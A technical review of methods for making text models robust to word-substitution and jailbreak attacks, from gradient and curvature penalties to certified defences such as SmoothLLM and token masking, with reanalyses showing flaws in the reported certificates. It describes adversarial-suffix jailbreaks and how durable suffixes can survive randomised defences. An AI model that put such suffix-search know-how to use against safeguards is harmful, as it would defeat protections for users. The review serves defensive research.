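Robustness methods for images transfer fairly directly to text when an attacker can only replace words with synonyms from a list. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) bounded every first derivative of a text model's output with respect to its input, collected the bounds in a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), and penalised them in training. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) added similar bounds on every second derivative, computed from the weights of LSTMs and convolutional networks, two older and smaller kinds of text model.

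They compared the two penalties with several defences. ATFL trains on adversarial texts. ASCC trains adversarially in embedding space, searching the region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. The table gives results for convolutional networks that classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and Yahoo questions into ten topics. The attack replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary.

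| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo, clean | Yahoo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 72.6% | 6.8% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 63.6% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 58.4% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 72.8% | 66.2% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.3% | 88.6% |

ASCC's results show that adversarial training on embeddings can protect against real word swaps about as well as training on adversarial texts. This is plausible because the corners of the region ASCC searches are actual words. Attacks on a chat model aren't limited to a list of permitted changes, so a region around the model's embeddings may not contain the prompts an attacker would write.

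S-GBT's large apparent lead is in accuracy under attack, measured only on inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives its accuracy under attack on all inputs, which is 63.8% for IMDB reviews and 56.1% for Yahoo questions. If the GBM figures were measured the same way, they become 68.8% and 48.2%, so the curvature penalty helps on Yahoo and hurts on IMDB. But every competing method has lower accuracy under attack than on clean text, which suggests that their figures may already cover all inputs. In that case, S-GBT does worse than GBM on both datasets.

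Bouri and colleagues call their gains certified robust accuracy, but the figures come from attacks. Their bound on how far the output can move adds a curvature term to the GBM limit, which already holds everywhere, so the sum is looser than the GBM limit alone. Suppose the slope is at most 3 everywhere and 1 at the input, the second derivative is at most 2, and the input moves by 0.5. The GBM limit on the output change is then 1.5, and the combined bound is 1.75. Using the slope at the input with the curvature limit, as the certificates for images do, would give 0.75. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does little for ReLU networks with max-pooling, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

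### JacHess and larger pretrained models

*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) applies slope and curvature penalties to transformers. Its method, JacHess, penalises the Jacobian and Hessian of each layer's output with respect to the token embeddings. It estimates both with random probes and, for the Hessian, samples only a few of each layer's output dimensions. Training alternates between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples and lowering the penalty on 1,000 unlabelled ones.

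They fine-tuned BERT, three sizes of OPT and Llama-2-7B on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as recognising sentiment and paraphrases. They tested robustness by adding random noise to the embeddings, and separately by replacing random tokens with a marker for unknown words. The table gives the increase in the average score over ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Clean text | 5% of tokens replaced | 20% of tokens replaced |
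|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.1 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| OPT-125M | 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Much of JacHess's advantage on corrupted text is already present on clean text. For OPT-6.7B, the entire advantage is present on clean text, so the results show no sign of extra robustness. The two smallest models gain the most from JacHess under heavy corruption.

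In Jukić and Šnajder's experiments, the curvature penalty contributed more than the slope penalty. Llama-2-7B scored 86.8 on clean text with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.3 with only the slope penalty, and 89.5 with both penalties. The pattern was the same for the other four models. In the image experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, a smaller gradient accounted for most of the gain, but they measured accuracy under attack rather than on ordinary inputs.

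JacHess also improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For Llama-2-7B, the average calibration error fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. Since confidence affects the curvature of the softmax loss, any comparison of curvature and robustness in these models would have to control for confidence. Tests with random noise and random corruption measure noise stability, and Jukić and Šnajder do not report results against an attacker who chooses the tokens.

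### Embedding noise as a probe for factual errors

Liew and colleagues developed their embedding-noise method to detect errors that a model repeats with confidence. Their hypothesis is that well-supported facts lie in flat regions of the loss, and memorised errors in sharp ones. They compute a score for each answer as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a separate program finds the named entity in the answer.
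2. They compute the gradient of the loss on that entity with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
3. They add Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings and compute the gradient again.
4. The score is the length of the first gradient times one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The score detected errors better than most alternatives. On questions where Llama-3-8B gave consistent answers, the score's AUROC was 0.72 for trivia questions and 0.78 for questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for the best other method. Across 100 trivia answers, half of them errors, the score correlated with the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian (correlation 0.855). On average, that eigenvalue was 2.5 times larger for the errors.

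However, this Hessian is taken with respect to the weights, and the noise is large. At the default setting, the noise is 8 times as long as the embeddings in Llama-2-7B, 14 times in Llama-3-8B and 47 times in Mistral-7B. For Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.813 when the noise was 14% as long as the embeddings and 0.807 at 141 times as long. Liew and colleagues conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss surface.

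A simpler explanation is that once the noise has destroyed the question, the second gradient probably points in an unrelated direction for every question. The cosine is then close to zero, and the score reduces to the length of the first gradient. That length depends strongly on the model's confidence in its answer and can be computed without noise. It may dominate the score at lower noise levels too. Testing the first gradient's length alone would show whether this explanation is correct.

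The theory also fits the score poorly, because the theorem linking noise to curvature requires the first gradient to be zero, which would make every score zero. When the team added the words "Please answer this:" instead of noise, the AUROC matched to four decimal places in all six tests. Such an exact match suggests a reporting error, so the comparison is not evidence that the noise matters. The method may still help find factual errors, but its success is not evidence that input-space curvature predicts resistance to attacks.

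### From flat weights to robust prompts

Chen and colleagues argue that a model whose abilities survive random changes to its weights should also resist changes to its prompt. They say a model has a basin of size σ if adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight hardly lowers its score. The certificate for Gaussian smoothing then applies to the weights. The noisy model's average score replaces the vote share, and the distance D that the weights move replaces the size of the image change.

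Swapping a token in the prompt is equivalent to changing the weights of the embedding layer, which are the token embeddings. For example, replacing the token "cat" with "dog" has the same effect as keeping "cat" and overwriting its embedding with that of "dog". The size of the weight change is the distance between the two embeddings. For several swaps, D is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

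This equivalence requires the attacker to change every occurrence of a token in the same way. Overwriting the embedding of "the" changes every "the" in the prompt, so no single change to the embedding layer reproduces an attack on only one of them. The bound also covers the average behaviour of models with noisy weights, not the model that people use. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and limit it to changes that keep the tokenisation stable, which excludes attacks that add many tokens or use random capital letters to change how words are split into tokens.

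Even where the argument applies, the certified distance is much shorter than a typical swap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported safety score is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003, so the score stays above one half for distances up to 0.0038. Typical swaps in the three models that Liew and colleagues tested are 50 to 280 times longer. An appendix instead gives σ as 0.03, which would extend the certified distance to 0.038, but that is still only a fifth of the shortest of these typical lengths.

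Chen and colleagues note that some tokens are close together, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, but that only a small fraction of swaps have a negligible effect. They found that basins grow with model size. Qwen2.5-32B had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter version, while the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, hardly had one. They infer from basin size, not from attack results, that larger models better resist attacks on their prompts. Even if the certified distance doubled, it would still be far shorter than the distance covered by a typical token swap.

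Their own experiments provide the strongest objection to using random noise as a guide. They also searched for the direction in weight space that did the most damage. A small step in that direction destroyed all the abilities they tested in every model, while random steps of the same length had no visible effect. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can therefore be flat under random noise but extremely sensitive in the worst direction, as image classifiers can.

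### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured input-space curvature in a current large language model and checked whether it predicts resistance to attacks. The closest work is *The Uncanny Valley*, in which Walter and colleagues extended their measurements of last-layer sharpness to language models. They found that adversarial prompts, unlike adversarial images, rarely reached a truly flat region, which they attribute to the discreteness of text and to comparatively weak attacks. A monitor that flags unusually flat inputs would therefore have less to detect in text than in images.

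One could test directly whether curvature predicts a language model's robustness without computing the full Hessian. For each prompt, one could use the input gradient to predict how several thousand single-token swaps change the loss, then run the model on those swaps and compare the predicted changes with the real ones. The prediction error measures how much the loss curves over steps that an attacker can take. One could then check whether, among prompts that the model refuses with similar confidence, those with smaller errors need more swaps before an attack succeeds. The result would still depend on choosing a loss that tracks harmful replies.

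### What replaces Gaussian noise in text certificates

Adding Gaussian noise to embeddings gives a valid certificate, but certifying a token swap takes too much noise. The certified radius is at most 3.8σ with 100,000 samples, so if each embedding has 4,096 numbers, covering a swap between two unrelated tokens would require a noise vector about 24 times as long as the embedding. Methods for certifying text models therefore change the characters or tokens themselves.

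SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, either at random positions or in a consecutive block. The model answers every copy, a classifier judges whether each reply is harmful, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that matches the majority verdict. The defence targets attacks that append an optimised suffix to a harmful request, because such suffixes tend to stop working after a few characters change.

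The certificate formalizes this tendency as an assumption that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters differ from the original. Given k, one can calculate the probability that random changes hit at least k characters of the suffix, and from that the probability that the majority vote is harmless. Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images needs no such assumption about the attack.

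Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. They used one attack that searches for suffixes with gradients and another that rewrites prompts in natural language. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. Two fitted curves for Llama-2 levelled off at 1.3% and 4.3%.

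They therefore propose a weaker assumption, under which a suffix with at least k changed characters still succeeds with a probability of at most ε. If α is the probability that a single copy gets a harmless reply, then

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k suffix characters change)

When 24 characters of a 240-character prompt are changed at random, at least 6 of the changes fall in its 100-character suffix 97.8% of the time. With ε = 0.05, α is then at least 0.93, and the probability that at least half of ten copies get harmless replies is above 99.99%. If the attack tolerates up to 9 changes and ε is 0.10, α is only guaranteed to be at least 0.52, and the guaranteed probability of at least half the replies being harmless falls to 68%.

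The calculation treats ε as a property of each suffix, but the fitted curves average over many suffixes. Suppose 4% of suffixes survive almost any change and the rest always fail. The average success rate is 4%, the same as if every suffix had a 4% chance on each copy. But majority voting doesn't stop the durable 4%, however many copies the defence uses. An attacker also has an incentive to look for durable suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random changes, and they fit the curves to known attacks, so their figure is an estimate for those attacks and does not guarantee protection against new ones.

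Hiding tokens makes it possible to certify robustness without assumptions about the attack. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, leave the fixed parts of a prompt intact, hide a random selection of the user's tokens, and take a majority vote over many such copies. They first fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden tokens, because models do poorly when much of the text is missing. On Llama-3-8B, a gradient-based attack succeeded 84.2% of the time without a defence, 3.5% with SmoothLLM and 1.2% with their method.

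The certificate depends on how many copies contain none of the changed tokens, because the attack leaves those copies unchanged. Let ρ be their share. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other votes. The leading verdict can then lose up to 1 − ρ of the votes and its rival can gain as many, so the proof requires the original margin to exceed 2(1 − ρ). But the threshold in the theorem is 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1, and the reported radii use this lower threshold.

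The difference invalidates most of the certificates. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to decide the vote. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof supports, for a long prompt and a nearly unanimous vote. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Median radius reported | Largest radius the proof supports | MMLU accuracy |
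|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 tokens | 67.9% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | 0 tokens | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, a rate at which the corrected condition certifies nothing. Keeping only 10% would protect against six changed tokens, but the model then scores nine points above guessing on MMLU. A typical adversarial suffix is also longer than six tokens, and the one in the SmoothLLM example is 100 characters long.
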